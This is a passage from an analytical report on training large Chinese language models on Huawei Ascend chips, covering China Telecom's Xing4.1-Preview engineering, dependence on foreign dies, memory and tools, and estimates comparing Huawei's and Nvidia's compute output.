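Post-training is also easier than pre-training. DeepSeek had already trained the model's router to spread tokens among the experts, which a new router has to learn during pre-training. Post-training also changes the parameters in much smaller steps. The learning rate sets the size of these steps, and in the team's published recipe for the supervised stage it peaks at 0.000005. Developers typically pre-train large models at rates tens of times higher, which makes training much more likely to become unstable.

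### Designing Xing4.1-Preview around the chip

China Telecom could choose its model's design, unlike the Shenzhen team, which had to work with DeepSeek's. China Telecom's engineers started with what the 910C does well. The chip multiplies matrices quickly, but its vector cores and memory are relatively weak, so a suitable model does as much of its computation as possible in large matrix multiplications.

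Every extra layer adds work for the vector cores, such as normalisation and routing, and the chips have to finish one layer before they start the next. So the engineers compared a deep, narrow design with a shallower, wider one:

| | Deep and narrow | Shallow and wide |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 60 | 45 |
| Experts per layer | 256 | 256 |
| Width of each expert | 1,536 | 2,048 |
| Experts used per token | 6 | 8 |

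The wide design has a quarter fewer layers but experts that are a third wider, so the two designs have the same number of expert parameters. The wide version trained about 10% faster, even though it does a third more expert arithmetic per token, and the engineers chose it. They report that it kept the model's quality, but *TeleChat to Xing4* documents the speed gain much more fully than any comparison of quality.

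For long texts, the model uses DeepSeek's sparse attention and shares the indexer's selections among several layers, much as LongCat-2.0 does. 量子位 reports that the indexer makes a new selection every four layers. In a Huawei simulator, these features let the model process a long prompt 4.68 times as fast as with its basic form of attention, but China Telecom warns that the gain may be smaller on real systems.

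### Training without a pipeline

China Telecom's biggest change to the training software was to remove pipeline parallelism. Each supernode holds a complete copy of the model, with the parameters sharded among its chips, so the chips constantly collect shards from each other only over the supernode's fast internal links. The supernodes have to exchange only gradients over the slower links between them. While a chip works on one layer during the backward pass, the software fetches the next layer's parameters and sends the previous layer's gradients.

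The engineers measured the effect of this and several other changes on 1,024 devices, with texts of 262,144 tokens:

| Setup | Seconds per step |
|---|---|
| Ordinary pipeline with four groups | 36.4 |
| Pipeline with smaller, interleaved blocks | 34.2 |
| Sharding within supernodes, no pipeline | 31.8 |
| The same, with a single owner for each optimiser calculation | 28.9 |
| The previous row, with selective recalculation | 26.9 |
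| The 28.9-second setup, with early training of the indexer | 24.5 |

The abstract of *TeleChat to Xing4* credits the removal of the pipeline with 16.1% more throughput, but these step times work out at 14.5%.

Using one device as the "owner" of a matrix avoids repeated work. Muon, the optimiser China Telecom uses, needs a whole matrix of gradients to calculate an update, but each device holds only a slice. In the simplest version, every device collects the whole matrix, does the same calculation and discards most of the result. With an owner, one device does the calculation for the group and sends each of the others its part.

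Like Meituan, China Telecom saves memory by recalculating some activations instead of storing them. The engineers measured how long each operator takes to run, t, and how much memory its result occupies, m. They then chose which results to keep by solving

maximise Σ xᵢtᵢ, subject to Σ xᵢmᵢ ≤ M,

where M is the spare memory and xᵢ is 1 if the software keeps result i and 0 if it recalculates it. In one layer, keeping the indexer's result takes 48 megabytes and saves 21.5 milliseconds. The result of sparse attention takes 516 megabytes and saves only 13.5, so it is a much worse use of the space.

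The last row of the table also concerns the indexer, which has its own training objective. The software previously kept the indexer's intermediate results in memory until the main backward pass reached them. It now calculates the indexer's gradients straight away, one layer at a time, so it can free most of that memory sooner.

The savings from the last two changes probably overlap, so it isn't clear how much they save together. Training the indexer early already avoids recalculating it, and its operators are the most compute-intensive ones that selective recalculation could skip.

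The table also comes from an unusually demanding case, training on long texts. In the fastest setup, each device did only about 17 trillion useful operations a second by the standard formula, a quarter of the speed in the *HyperParallel-FSDP* test. The formula leaves out much of the attention computation, which is heavy for texts this long. Changes to the indexer would help less on the shorter texts that make up most of pre-training.

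According to 量子位, the engineers said in a livestream that they had reached 60% of the performance of equivalent Nvidia hardware at the start, and had since raised their training efficiency to 93%. Outsiders can't check these figures because China Telecom hasn't published the full run's utilisation or the number of training tokens.

### Keeping thousands of chips running

A cluster this large breaks down often, and each time engineers have to isolate the faulty part and restart from the last saved copy. The share of time that a cluster is available depends on the time between failures, F, and the time it takes to recover, r:

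availability = F / (F + r)

China Telecom's cluster of about 10,000 chips was available only 81.8% of the time when it first started up, a loss of more than four hours a day, according to the technology outlet 智东西's *国芯训国模，真交卷了* (2026). 量子位 reports that recovery used to take three hours and now takes minutes. If every stoppage took three hours, 81.8% availability would mean the cluster failed after about every 13.5 hours of running. Cutting recovery to ten minutes would then raise availability to 98.8%, even if the chips failed just as often.

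That is close to the 99.1% that 智东西 says China Telecom eventually reached. 量子位 reports a lower figure, over 96%, perhaps for a different period or definition. Both figures come from the company. Quick recovery probably made more difference than better hardware, but the engineers also worked on the hardware. Before the cluster went into service, they inspected its computing, network and storage equipment and found more than 150 hidden faults. They also built a monitoring screen that lets them go from an alert to the affected training step and its logs without connecting to the machines.

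A chip that runs late is harder to notice than one that fails, and it holds up all the others. The delay often starts in the host machine, whose CPU loads data and sends instructions to the AI chips. If a background task such as logging briefly takes over the CPU, one chip starts late. China Telecom reserved certain CPU cores for training and moved background tasks to others. This raised throughput by 1–2% on 512 chips and by 5–10% on 8,192, where at least one machine is more likely to be late at any moment.

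### How good is Xing4.1-Preview?

After pre-training, China Telecom used software called TeleGym to train the model to work as an agent. Some agent tasks take much longer than others, so the chips could spend a lot of time waiting for the slowest to finish. TeleGym lets one set of chips attempt tasks while another updates the model. If new parameters arrive in the middle of a task, the model pauses, switches to them and continues. TeleGym records which version of the model produced each part of an attempt, because the training calculation depends on it.

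In November 2026, Xing4.1-Preview came third in two rankings by the Chinese evaluation project SuperCLUE. It scored 96.2 for agent tasks, level with one other model and 0.4 points behind the two leaders, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash. Scores this close to the maximum reveal little about which model is best. Its programming score of 73.3 is more informative, since DeepSeek-V4-Flash, in fourth place, was ten points behind.

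智东西 also tried the model on five office and programming tasks. Its review was generally enthusiastic but found that the model sometimes failed to keep details consistent across several long documents, and that its code could be improved. Xing4.1-Preview is therefore a competitive Chinese model of its size, at least on these tests, which provide little evidence of how it compares with the best American models.

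### Which methods would work for a trillion parameters?

The Shenzhen team's routines should carry over most directly to pre-training, because they already work on a 1.6-trillion-parameter model and pre-training uses the same forward and backward calculations. Moving the optimiser's data to host memory should help for the same reason. Reserving processor cores, as China Telecom did, would probably help even more on a larger cluster. Any lab that designs a new model for the 910C can also make it wide and shallow.

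It's less certain that a lab could do without a pipeline. China Telecom removed its pipeline for a model with 285 billion parameters, while the Shenzhen team kept one for a model more than five times as large. Memory is part of the reason. A supernode of 384 chips has about 49 terabytes of memory. At 16 bytes per parameter, a complete copy of a 1.6-trillion-parameter model takes up just over half of that and leaves some room for activations, but a 3-trillion-parameter model would take up 48 terabytes and leave almost none. Muon needs less memory because it keeps only one running average, and a lab could also use host memory or a larger supernode. However, neither team has published a test of a pipeline-free system at this size.

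The largest published test of China Telecom's approach used a model with 505 billion parameters on 384 chips, and *HyperParallel-FSDP* reports measurements from only 21 steps. Collecting and distributing slices of the model took 2.9% of the time, while sending tokens between experts took 19.5%, a far larger share than in Shenzhen. Once engineers have dealt with the other delays, expert traffic may become the main one, and the method that the Shenzhen team rejected might then be worthwhile.

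No public account shows how well these methods work over weeks on tens of thousands of chips. If failures are five times as frequent on 50,000 chips as on 10,000, China Telecom's early failure rate would mean one failure every 2.7 hours. If each recovery took three hours, the cluster would be available less than half the time. Ten-minute recoveries would raise availability to 94%, but a team that saved a copy of the model once an hour would lose an average of half an hour of work per failure, reducing its useful time to about 77%. Meituan says it finished a run of this size using operators it wrote itself, but it hasn't published its failure rate or recovery times.

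China Telecom is training a trillion-parameter model in the Xing 4 series and has run into problems that didn't appear with the 285-billion-parameter model. 量子位 reports that the larger model at one point had a lower prediction error than the smaller one but did worse on tests. The engineers traced this to differences of around a percent between the numbers the model produced in training and in inference. They had tolerated such differences in the smaller model, but in the larger one they had to compare the calculations layer by layer until the results agreed to within 8 parts in 100 million. Some training data that had caused no trouble for the smaller model also produced sudden jumps in the larger one's training curves.

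## How much of the hardware still depends on foreign suppliers?

Huawei's Ascend 910C, which China Telecom used for Xing4.1-Preview and Meituan probably used for LongCat-2.0, is a Chinese design with important foreign parts. A Canadian firm took several samples apart in 2025 and found processor dies from Taiwan and memory from South Korea. Huawei's newer 950 series relies much more on Chinese factories for both, but those factories still need foreign tools and materials. It is therefore fair to say that China couldn't have built the clusters behind these models on its own.

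### Designing the chip

The American companies Synopsys and Cadence and the German-owned Siemens EDA dominate the market for chip-design software. In 2023 Huawei said it and its Chinese partners had developed their own tools for 14-nanometre chips. The Ascends are 7-nanometre chips, which have denser transistors and are harder to design. A teardown can identify the factory that made a die but not the software used to design it, so outsiders can't tell how much Huawei relied on foreign software to design the Ascends. Epoch AI lists design software among the areas where Huawei still needs major advances to meet its density target for 2031.

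The host machines in an Ascend cluster also need ordinary processors. Huawei's Kunpeng processors use an instruction set (the list of basic commands a processor understands) from the British company Arm. This dependence is mild because Huawei designs the circuits itself, and a finished design keeps working without further deliveries from Arm. But Huawei would need Arm's permission to adopt later versions of the instruction set.

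### Who made the 910C's dies?

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020 because of US sanctions. In October 2024, TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to identify their makers, found TSMC parts in a Huawei Ascend 910B, the 910C's predecessor. By then, TSMC had received a suspicious order for a similar chip and reported it to the US Commerce Department, according to DIGITIMES Asia's *TSMC flags potential Huawei chip violation to US, raising export control concerns*.

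Officially, TSMC had made the dies for Sophgo, a Chinese company. Epoch AI says Huawei used Sophgo as a front to buy about $500 million worth of 7-nanometre wafers in 2024. TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo and says it followed all the rules, but Blablová and Rahman reported in July 2025 that the company could face a fine of more than $1 billion.

Estimates differ on how many dies Huawei obtained. A CSIS report, which TrendForce summarised in March 2025, put the number at over 2 million, enough for a million 910Cs. In April SemiAnalysis estimated 2.9 million, enough for 800,000 of the single-die 910B and 1.05 million 910Cs.

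These were estimates of what Huawei could build, and direct evidence about the 910C came later that year. On 25 August, TechInsights (2025) announced that it had obtained a 910C and completed its first analyses. On 3 October, Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported that TechInsights had examined multiple samples and concluded that TSMC made their dies.

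SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, also makes Ascend dies, but there is much less evidence of how many. According to an article on 3dtested, SMIC began to increase production in the third quarter of 2024 and allegedly reached hundreds of thousands of units eventually. The teardowns described here cover only a few samples, which may not be typical, so they can't show what share of all 910Cs contain SMIC dies.

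The published estimates leave room for a very small share. Epoch AI's figures for late 2024 and 2025 imply about 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs. It assumes that 80% of chips survive packaging, the stage at which a factory joins the dies and memory into one unit. Huawei would therefore have needed

(300,000 × 1 + 610,000 × 2) / 0.8 = 1.9 million dies.

Even the lower estimate of TSMC's deliveries would cover that. If SemiAnalysis's estimate of 2.9 million is right, about a million dies would remain, enough for another 400,000 910Cs in 2026. Fewer would remain if Huawei had used many of the dies earlier in 2024. Huawei didn't need SMIC to make any of the dies in these chips, though SMIC could have made some.

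The Decoder reported in September 2025 that SemiAnalysis expected Huawei's stock of foreign-made dies to run out within nine months. On that estimate, Huawei would have had to rely on Chinese factories for new dies from about the middle of 2026, unless it had found another way to get them from abroad.

### Memory from South Korea

High-bandwidth memory is harder for China to replace than processor dies. Manufacturers make it by stacking thin memory dies and connecting them through thousands of tiny vertical channels. Nvidia's suppliers are SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States. GMX's *Huawei ‘powered top AI chips with tech from Samsung’* reported that the dismantled 910Cs contained HBM2E, an older generation, from both Samsung and SK Hynix.

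Chinese companies bought huge quantities in late 2024, before US controls on this memory took effect in January 2025. Design & Reuse's *China's AI Chip Ambitions Limited by HBM Memory Supply, Notes Report* gives SemiAnalysis's estimate of 11.4 million stacks from Samsung alone, while Epoch AI puts the total at about 13 million. Epoch AI then works out how much Huawei had left at the start of 2026. It assumes that 80% of the stockpile, or 10.4 million stacks, went to Huawei. Each stack holds 16 gigabytes, so a 910B needs four and a 910C needs eight. Allowing for failures in packaging, Huawei had used

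(300,000 × 4 + 610,000 × 8) / 0.8 = 7.6 million stacks.

That leaves 2.8 million, enough for

2.8 million × 0.8 / 8 = 280,000 more 910Cs.

Epoch AI adds 150,000 for smuggled memory, which it thinks left part of the stockpile unused in 2025. It infers the amount of smuggling from unusually high sales at two of Samsung's distributors and calls the estimate highly speculative.

By September 2025, SemiAnalysis considered memory a tighter limit than processor dies. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) called it "the bottleneck" in the subtitle of *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. But a small training cluster uses very little of the stockpile. The 8,192 chips behind Xing4.1-Preview contain about 66,000 memory stacks, or half a percent of Epoch AI's total. Meituan's cluster would have needed between 200,000 and 400,000 stacks, depending on whether its 50,000 "chips" were single dies or complete 910Cs.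 Neither project would have strained the supply by itself, so they don't show that China has solved its memory problem.

### Huawei's own memory

On 18 September 2025, Huawei announced that the 950 series would use Huawei's own memory. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reveals long-range Ascend chip roadmap* described it as in-house HBM to compete with SK Hynix and Samsung. According to TrendForce, the version in the 950PR inference chip is called HiBL 1.0.

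Epoch AI doubts that HiBL 1.0 is high-bandwidth memory (HBM). It moves data half as fast as the 910C's memory, and in a picture said to show the chip, the memory modules are too far from the processor dies for HBM. Epoch AI thinks it is closer to LPDDR, the cheaper memory used in phones, or a custom design. The likely manufacturer is CXMT, China's largest memory company, which was making a lot of LPDDR by early 2026. If so, "in-house" would mean that Huawei specified the memory and another Chinese company made it.

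CXMT's role in the 950PR seems plausible, but no teardown has confirmed it. Huawei still buys Samsung memory for other products. According to Tom's Hardware, SemiAnalysis took apart a phone with Huawei's Kirin 9030 Pro chip in 2026 and found Samsung LPDDR memory, though some of the larger versions contained CXMT memory.

The 950DT, the version for training, needs faster memory that phone technology can't provide. CXMT and a smaller Chinese company, XMC, have begun to make HBM, but Epoch AI judges Chinese HBM to be two generations behind the best. It estimates where the memory for all of Huawei's 2026 chips will come from:

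| Chip | Estimated number in 2026 | Type of memory | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower than HBM | China |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | HBM | South Korea, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM | China (CXMT and XMC) |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | HBM | Abroad, smuggled |

About a third of these chips depend on foreign memory. But half of the total are 950PRs, which Huawei designed for inference. Of the 750,000 chips with HBM, which are best suited to training, 510,000 (68%) use foreign memory. China has therefore made much less progress in replacing foreign memory for training than the overall figure suggests.

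China's reliance on foreign HBM should fall quickly. SemiAnalysis estimates, which Epoch AI uses, show CXMT starting 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025, 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI assumes a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip, which means much of the growth in 2026 will appear only in chips made in 2027. Huawei also has to share CXMT's output with other Chinese chip designers.

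Even 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM are a lot for a single lab. They would fill 29 of Huawei's 8,192-chip supernodes, and many large training runs use about as many chips as one or two supernodes hold. By 2027 a Chinese lab could plausibly train a trillion-parameter model on chips that, unlike the 910C, have both dies and memory made in China.

### What SMIC can make

SMIC makes the 950's dies with its N+3 process, the third generation of its 7-nanometre technology. The best lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon with light, use extreme ultraviolet light. They come almost exclusively from the Dutch company ASML, and export controls keep them out of China. SMIC has to use older machines with longer wavelengths, which can't print such fine patterns in one go. It splits each dense pattern into several sparser ones and prints them in turn, which takes longer, costs more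 and creates more opportunities for error.

The method works surprisingly well. In *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) measured wiring in a Huawei phone chip that was about 10% more tightly spaced than in Intel's newest processors. They warn that the comparison is cherry-picked. Overall, SMIC's N+3 process packs transistors about as densely as TSMC's N6, a refined version of TSMC's 7-nanometre process. The TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its Rubin chips is about twice as dense, according to Epoch AI.

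Large AI chips are much harder to make this way than small phone chips. Yield, the share of dies that work, falls with the size of the die roughly according to

Y = e^(−D × A),

where D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the area of the die. Epoch AI gives an example in which 70% of the dies for a 137-square-millimetre phone chip are good. That implies 0.0026 defects per square millimetre. At the same rate, 18% of dies the size of the 910C's (665 square millimetres) would be free of defects, and 35% of dies the size of the 950's (400). A wafer also holds more of the smaller dies, so Huawei would get over three times as many perfect ones from it.

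The 70% is an assumption, so these aren't SMIC's real yields. In July 2025, Blablová and Rahman put SMIC's real yields below 50% for 7-nanometre chips, compared with 90% at TSMC, but yields also depend on the chip. In March 2026, TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* concluded that low yields would make N+3 unviable for data-centre chips. It added that China might continue with the process out of national pride even if it failed commercially.

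SemiAnalysis's tests of a working 950PR have since confirmed that Huawei can produce such chips. Huawei also switches off faulty units, which lets it use many dies that the simple formula counts as failures. TechInsights may still be right about the cost, but a company that can't buy from TSMC may accept a yield that would bankrupt an ordinary chipmaker, especially if the state helps pay for it.

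### The tools behind the factories

The Chinese companies SMIC and CXMT have factories full of foreign equipment. SemiAnalysis wrote in April 2025 that the two had received tens of billions of dollars' worth of tools and were still importing large amounts of chemicals and materials that only one foreign supplier makes. This dependence continues after the machines are installed, because they need spare parts and the factories use up chemicals every day.

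Huawei is also trying to replace the foreign tools. The Decoder reports that Huawei has set up a toolmaker, SiCarrier, and is expanding its own chip factories. SemiAnalysis expected those factories to rival or surpass SMIC's capacity in 2026. Lithography is the furthest behind. Epoch AI doubts that China will produce its own version of ASML's most advanced machines before 2030, and expects SMIC to remain limited to about 5-nanometre density until then.

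Packaging is one of China's strengths. Companies such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have assembled chips for foreign customers for decades. The 910C was still difficult to package. TrendForce reports that, according to CSIS's industry sources, about 75% were getting through this stage in early 2025. Chinese packagers also buy much of their equipment from abroad, but Washington restricts less of it. Epoch AI finds that the controls don't cover most machines for aligning and bonding dies, including those from the Dutch company Besi and the Austrian company EV Group. They do cover tools for filling the vertical channels in stacked chips, and partly cover the tools that cut those channels. These restrictions affect HBM, which depends on the channels and is already the part of the chip where China is weakest.

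Chinese companies seem to be buying bonding machines while they can. China's share of Besi's sales rose from 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter. There are also Chinese alternatives, such as the machine that toolmaker Naura presented in March 2026 for hybrid bonding, which joins dies directly by their copper contacts.

Less is known about the optical modules and switches that connect the chips, because the teardowns of the 910C cover only the processor and its memory. Chinese companies are among the world's biggest makers of optical modules, but the signal-processing chips inside them often come from American designers. Without a teardown of Huawei's modules, it isn't clear whether they also rely on American-designed chips.

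### Self-reliance, according to its supporters and sceptics

Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi Jinping at a meeting in February 2025 that recent breakthroughs had eased his worries about advanced chips. He was leading a network of more than 2,000 Chinese companies that aimed for over 70% self-sufficiency across the semiconductor supply chain by 2028. CSIS advised American policymakers to take this seriously. But even this ambitious target would leave up to 30% of the supply chain dependent on other countries, and a factory can't run if an essential chemical or machine is missing.

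China Telecom makes a narrower claim for Xing4.1-Preview. *中国电信发布星辰大模型Xing4.1-Preview 芯片、框架、训练全流程国产化* (杨, 2026) reports that on 4 December 2026 the company said the chips, the software framework and the whole training process were domestic. The Chinese word for "domestic" in such statements, *guochan*, literally means "produced in the country", but the industry uses it more loosely. China Telecom's statement is accurate in the looser sense but probably wrong in the literal one.

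The Chinese technology press tends to treat domestic chips as a necessity. 智东西 wrote on 30 November that they had gone from a backup plan to something the whole industry had to deal with, because access to foreign computing power had just tightened again. It also acknowledged that only a handful of major models with more than 100 billion parameters had been trained from start to finish on domestic chips and software.

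SemiAnalysis, quoted by Wccftech, says it is a common misconception that the 910C is Chinese-made, citing its memory from Samsung, wafers from TSMC and equipment from the United States, the Netherlands and Japan. That criticism is correct for the 910C but is becoming less so for Huawei's products as a whole. With the 950 series, the foreign contribution is moving from the parts inside the chip to the machines and materials used to make it. Dependence on these is harder to see in a teardown, and losing a supplier takes longer to hurt production.

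### What the two models can claim

The chip used to train Xing4.1-Preview is easier to identify because the model's developer names it. 第一财经's *中电信发布基于昇腾超节点训练千亿参数MoE大模型Xing4.1-Preview* (2026) reports that Huawei also confirmed on its social media account that China Telecom trained the model on Atlas 900 A3 supernodes. Only indirect evidence, including the network speed that xyzlabs mentions, suggests that LongCat-2.0 was trained on the 910C, and neither Meituan nor Huawei has confirmed it.

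| Claim | LongCat-2.0 | Xing4.1-Preview |
|---|---|---|
| No Nvidia or AMD accelerators | Probably true | True, by both companies' accounts |
| Chinese-designed accelerators | Very probably true | True, by both companies' accounts |
| Processor dies from a Chinese factory | Unknown | Unknown |
| Memory from a Chinese factory | Almost certainly false if the chips were 910Cs | Almost certainly false |
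| Wholly Chinese supply chain, including factory tools | False | False |

The main thing outsiders can't determine is where the dies were made. The 910Cs in a given cluster could contain TSMC dies, SMIC dies or a mixture. Meituan's are somewhat more likely to contain TSMC dies, because its cluster was running by early 2026, when Huawei probably still had some of its stockpile of TSMC dies. A teardown of a few chips from each cluster, or Huawei's production records, would help settle this.

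The source of the memory is less uncertain. Chinese companies made very little HBM before 2026, and Epoch AI expects what they make now to go into the 950DT. The last row applies whichever chip Meituan used, since even a chip from SMIC with memory from CXMT would have been made using foreign machines.

### Foreign software and training data

Both models also depend on foreign software. *TeleChat to Xing4* describes using SGLang, an open-source program that started at American universities, to generate the model's answers during post-training. Meituan recommends versions of SGLang for running LongCat-2.0 on Nvidia and Chinese chips. Anyone can copy and modify SGLang, so the US government would find it very hard to cut off access.

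Training data could be a more important dependence. Developers often use existing models to write practice tasks or grade answers, and a new model can learn a good deal from a stronger one this way. China Telecom says its data is self-developed. For Xing 4, AI agents invented office and programming tasks, and other agents tried them to weed out the faulty ones. On some tasks, a model could also do the grading. The account of this process doesn't name the models the agents used, and Meituan's model page doesn't give the source of its post-training data. Either company could have trained entirely on Chinese chips and still have used material from American models.

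## How much training can China do on its own chips, and which labs are switching?

Huawei will probably make enough chips in 2026 for hundreds of training runs the size of LongCat-2.0's. But those chips will have less than 4% of the total computing power of the chips Nvidia makes that year, and Chinese companies need many of the Huawei chips for inference. Alibaba has confirmed that it is training its next model on its own chips, and DeepSeek reportedly plans to move its training to Huawei in 2027. Moonshot reportedly depended on Nvidia chips in foreign data centres for Kimi K3.

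### Chip output in one unit

Epoch AI converts chips to H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of Nvidia's H100. The Ascend 910C has no native 8-bit mode, so Epoch AI compares its 16-bit speed instead. By this measure, a 910C counts as about 0.76 of an H100 and an Ascend 950 as about 0.51. Nvidia's B200 and B300 each count as about 2.5.

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. About 430,000 are 910Cs and the rest are 950s, so their combined output is

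(430,000 × 0.76) + (1,070,000 × 0.51) ≈ 870,000 H100-equivalents,

close to the 880,000 that Epoch AI gives. It expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips worth 23 million H100s. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) put the gap at roughly 25 times.

The Huawei figure comes from estimates of how much memory the company can get, and it matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million chips. At the most favourable end of Epoch AI's range, Huawei would reach 6% of Nvidia's output. This comparison uses peak speeds, so the real gap may be wider. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for 80% of the computing power from Chinese-designed chips, which would make the Chinese total about 1.1 million H100-equivalents.

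The outlook for 2027 is less certain, because Huawei should have used up its stockpile of foreign memory by then. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if the company had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory.

Epoch AI's inputs allow a rough estimate for 2027. Epoch AI expects the memory maker CXMT to increase the number of wafers it starts for this memory from 30,000 a month at the end of 2026 to 55,000 a month a year later. If it takes five months to turn a wafer into a finished chip, the chips finished in 2027 would use about 385,000 wafers, nearly four times as many as those finished in 2026. Huawei's share of CXMT's output would fall slightly, from 75% to 70%. The number of Ascend 950DTs with Chinese memory would then rise from 240,000 in 2026 to about 860,000 in 2027, equivalent to 440,000 H100s.

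If Huawei also made another 750,000 950PR chips, which use slower memory, its 2027 total would be about 820,000 H100-equivalents, slightly less than in 2026. Smuggled memory, better yields or the faster Ascend 960 would raise that figure. But even if Huawei replaces most of its foreign memory in 2027, it might produce hardly any more computing power than in 2026.

The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, found that Huawei's share would fall between 2026 and 2027 even under more generous assumptions about Huawei's production, because Nvidia's output is growing faster.

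| Year and assumption | Huawei chips | Huawei output (H100-equivalents) | Nvidia output (H100-equivalents) | Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026, all sources of memory | 1.5 million | 880,000 | 23 million | Just under 4%, at most 6% | Epoch AI |
| 2026, generous case | 2 million | – | – | 4% | Council on Foreign Relations |
| 2027, only Chinese high-bandwidth memory | About 860,000 | About 440,000 | – | About 1% | Share from Epoch AI, the rest calculated from its inputs |
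| 2027, generous case | 4 million | – | – | 2% | Council on Foreign Relations |
| 2028, only Chinese high-bandwidth memory | – | About 1 million | Nearly 100 million | About 1% | Epoch AI |

*A dash means that no comparable figure is available. The rows for Chinese high-bandwidth memory leave out the 950PR.*

Huawei does better on memory bandwidth, which matters more for inference. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to provide 1.4% of Nvidia's total bandwidth in 2026 and 3.2% in 2028 if they use only Chinese high-bandwidth memory.

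*AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026) reports that China's industry ministry wants the country to have 9,800 exaflops of AI computing capacity by 2030, with $532 billion of planned investment over five years. An exaflop is a quintillion operations a second. If the ministry is counting 16-bit operations, its target equals about 10 million H100s, less than half of what Nvidia will produce in 2026.

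### What satellites show at Horinger

Pre-training works best when all the chips are in one place, so national chip output is a poor guide to the largest run a Chinese lab could attempt. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) examines a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of China's largest AI data centres.

Cottier and Bye began with the cooling equipment in satellite photographs. Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so the number and size of the cooling units indicate how much power the computers inside can draw. Cottier and Bye left out one zone because it had few cooling towers, which suggested that it didn't hold AI servers, since these use far more power in the same space than ordinary ones. The four remaining buildings had enough cooling for 286 megawatts of computing equipment. Three appeared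 to be in use. In some images, for example, the fans had coloured "ghosts", which indicate that they were turning.

The photographs don't show which chips are inside, so Cottier and Bye inferred this from estimates of Huawei's sales, assuming that chips go into service four months after Huawei sells them. They estimated that the campus was running about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000.

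The world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing capacity as Horinger. Colossus 2 is equal to about 1.1 million H100s, more than all the chips Huawei is expected to make in 2026. Cottier and Bye searched for other large Chinese sites and found only two that were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that Horinger will grow to 104,000 H100-equivalents when its fourth building opens, probably in late December, and to 141,000 in early 2028. Reaching 141,000 depends on one more building, which Huawei reportedly intends to fill with Ascend 950s.

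### How many LongCats is that?

Meituan used about 50,000 devices for roughly 35 days to pre-train LongCat-2.0, or 1.75 million device-days. If the devices were complete 910Cs, the run took 1.33 million H100-equivalent days. If they were single dies, it took half as many, 0.67 million. A full year's use of everything Huawei makes in 2026 would provide

880,000 × 365 ≈ 321 million H100-equivalent days,

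enough for about 240 such runs if Meituan was counting complete chips, or 480 if it was counting dies.

Huawei designed some of those chips, the 950PRs, for inference rather than training. Without them, the number falls to between 130 and 270. The 950DTs with Chinese high-bandwidth memory could support between 30 and 70 by themselves. Both ranges are far above the number of Chinese labs that want to train a model this large.

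A bigger model would put more strain on China's supply, because it needs many chips in one place. The 910Cs at Horinger could repeat the LongCat-2.0 run in 8 to 17 days, and at the same utilisation Colossus 2 could do it in about a day. Alibaba plans models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Alibaba Unveils Roadmap on Full-Stack AI Strategy* (2026), a company press release. Suppose that the largest has 10 trillion parameters, of which 3% are active, and learns from 50 trillion tokens (the last two figures are invented):

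C = 6 × (300 × 10⁹) × (50 × 10¹²) = 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is about nine times as much as LongCat-2.0 took. It would occupy Horinger for two and a half to five months, and the lab would also need time for experiments. Colossus 2 could do it in about a week to a week and a half.

### Why inference takes so many chips

A successful model can soon use more computation to answer requests than it took to pre-train. Inference needs only the forward pass, or about two operations per active parameter for each token. Owl Alpha, the free model that was probably a preview of LongCat-2.0, handled about 559 billion tokens a day at its peak. A year at that rate would take

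2 × (48 × 10⁹) × (559 × 10⁹) × 365 ≈ 2.0 × 10²⁵ operations,

twice as much as LongCat-2.0's pre-training. This was the traffic of one model on one marketplace. Operators can reduce the work by storing the results for text that the model has already read. On the other hand, chips often do fewer useful operations a second during inference than in training.

DeepSeek has already run into this limit. When it released V4 in April, it warned that it would have trouble handling enough traffic until the second half of the year, when it expected more Ascend 950s, according to the South China Morning Post. Fortune reported that DeepSeek also expected to lower V4-Pro's prices as Huawei made more of the chips. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reported in September that Huawei had put off selling its AI chips abroad because it couldn't meet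 demand at home.

American labs have much more computing capacity to divide between training and inference. Epoch AI calculates from OpenAI's published power capacity that OpenAI has about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, nearly twice what Huawei will produce for all its customers in 2026.

### DeepSeek: Nvidia for V4, perhaps Huawei for V5

DeepSeek reportedly trained V4 mostly on Nvidia chips, and an unnamed Trump administration official has said these included Nvidia's most advanced ones. V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters and was trained on more than 32 trillion tokens, so its training took about 9.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is slightly less than LongCat-2.0 took, so the size of the run doesn't explain the choice of Nvidia chips.

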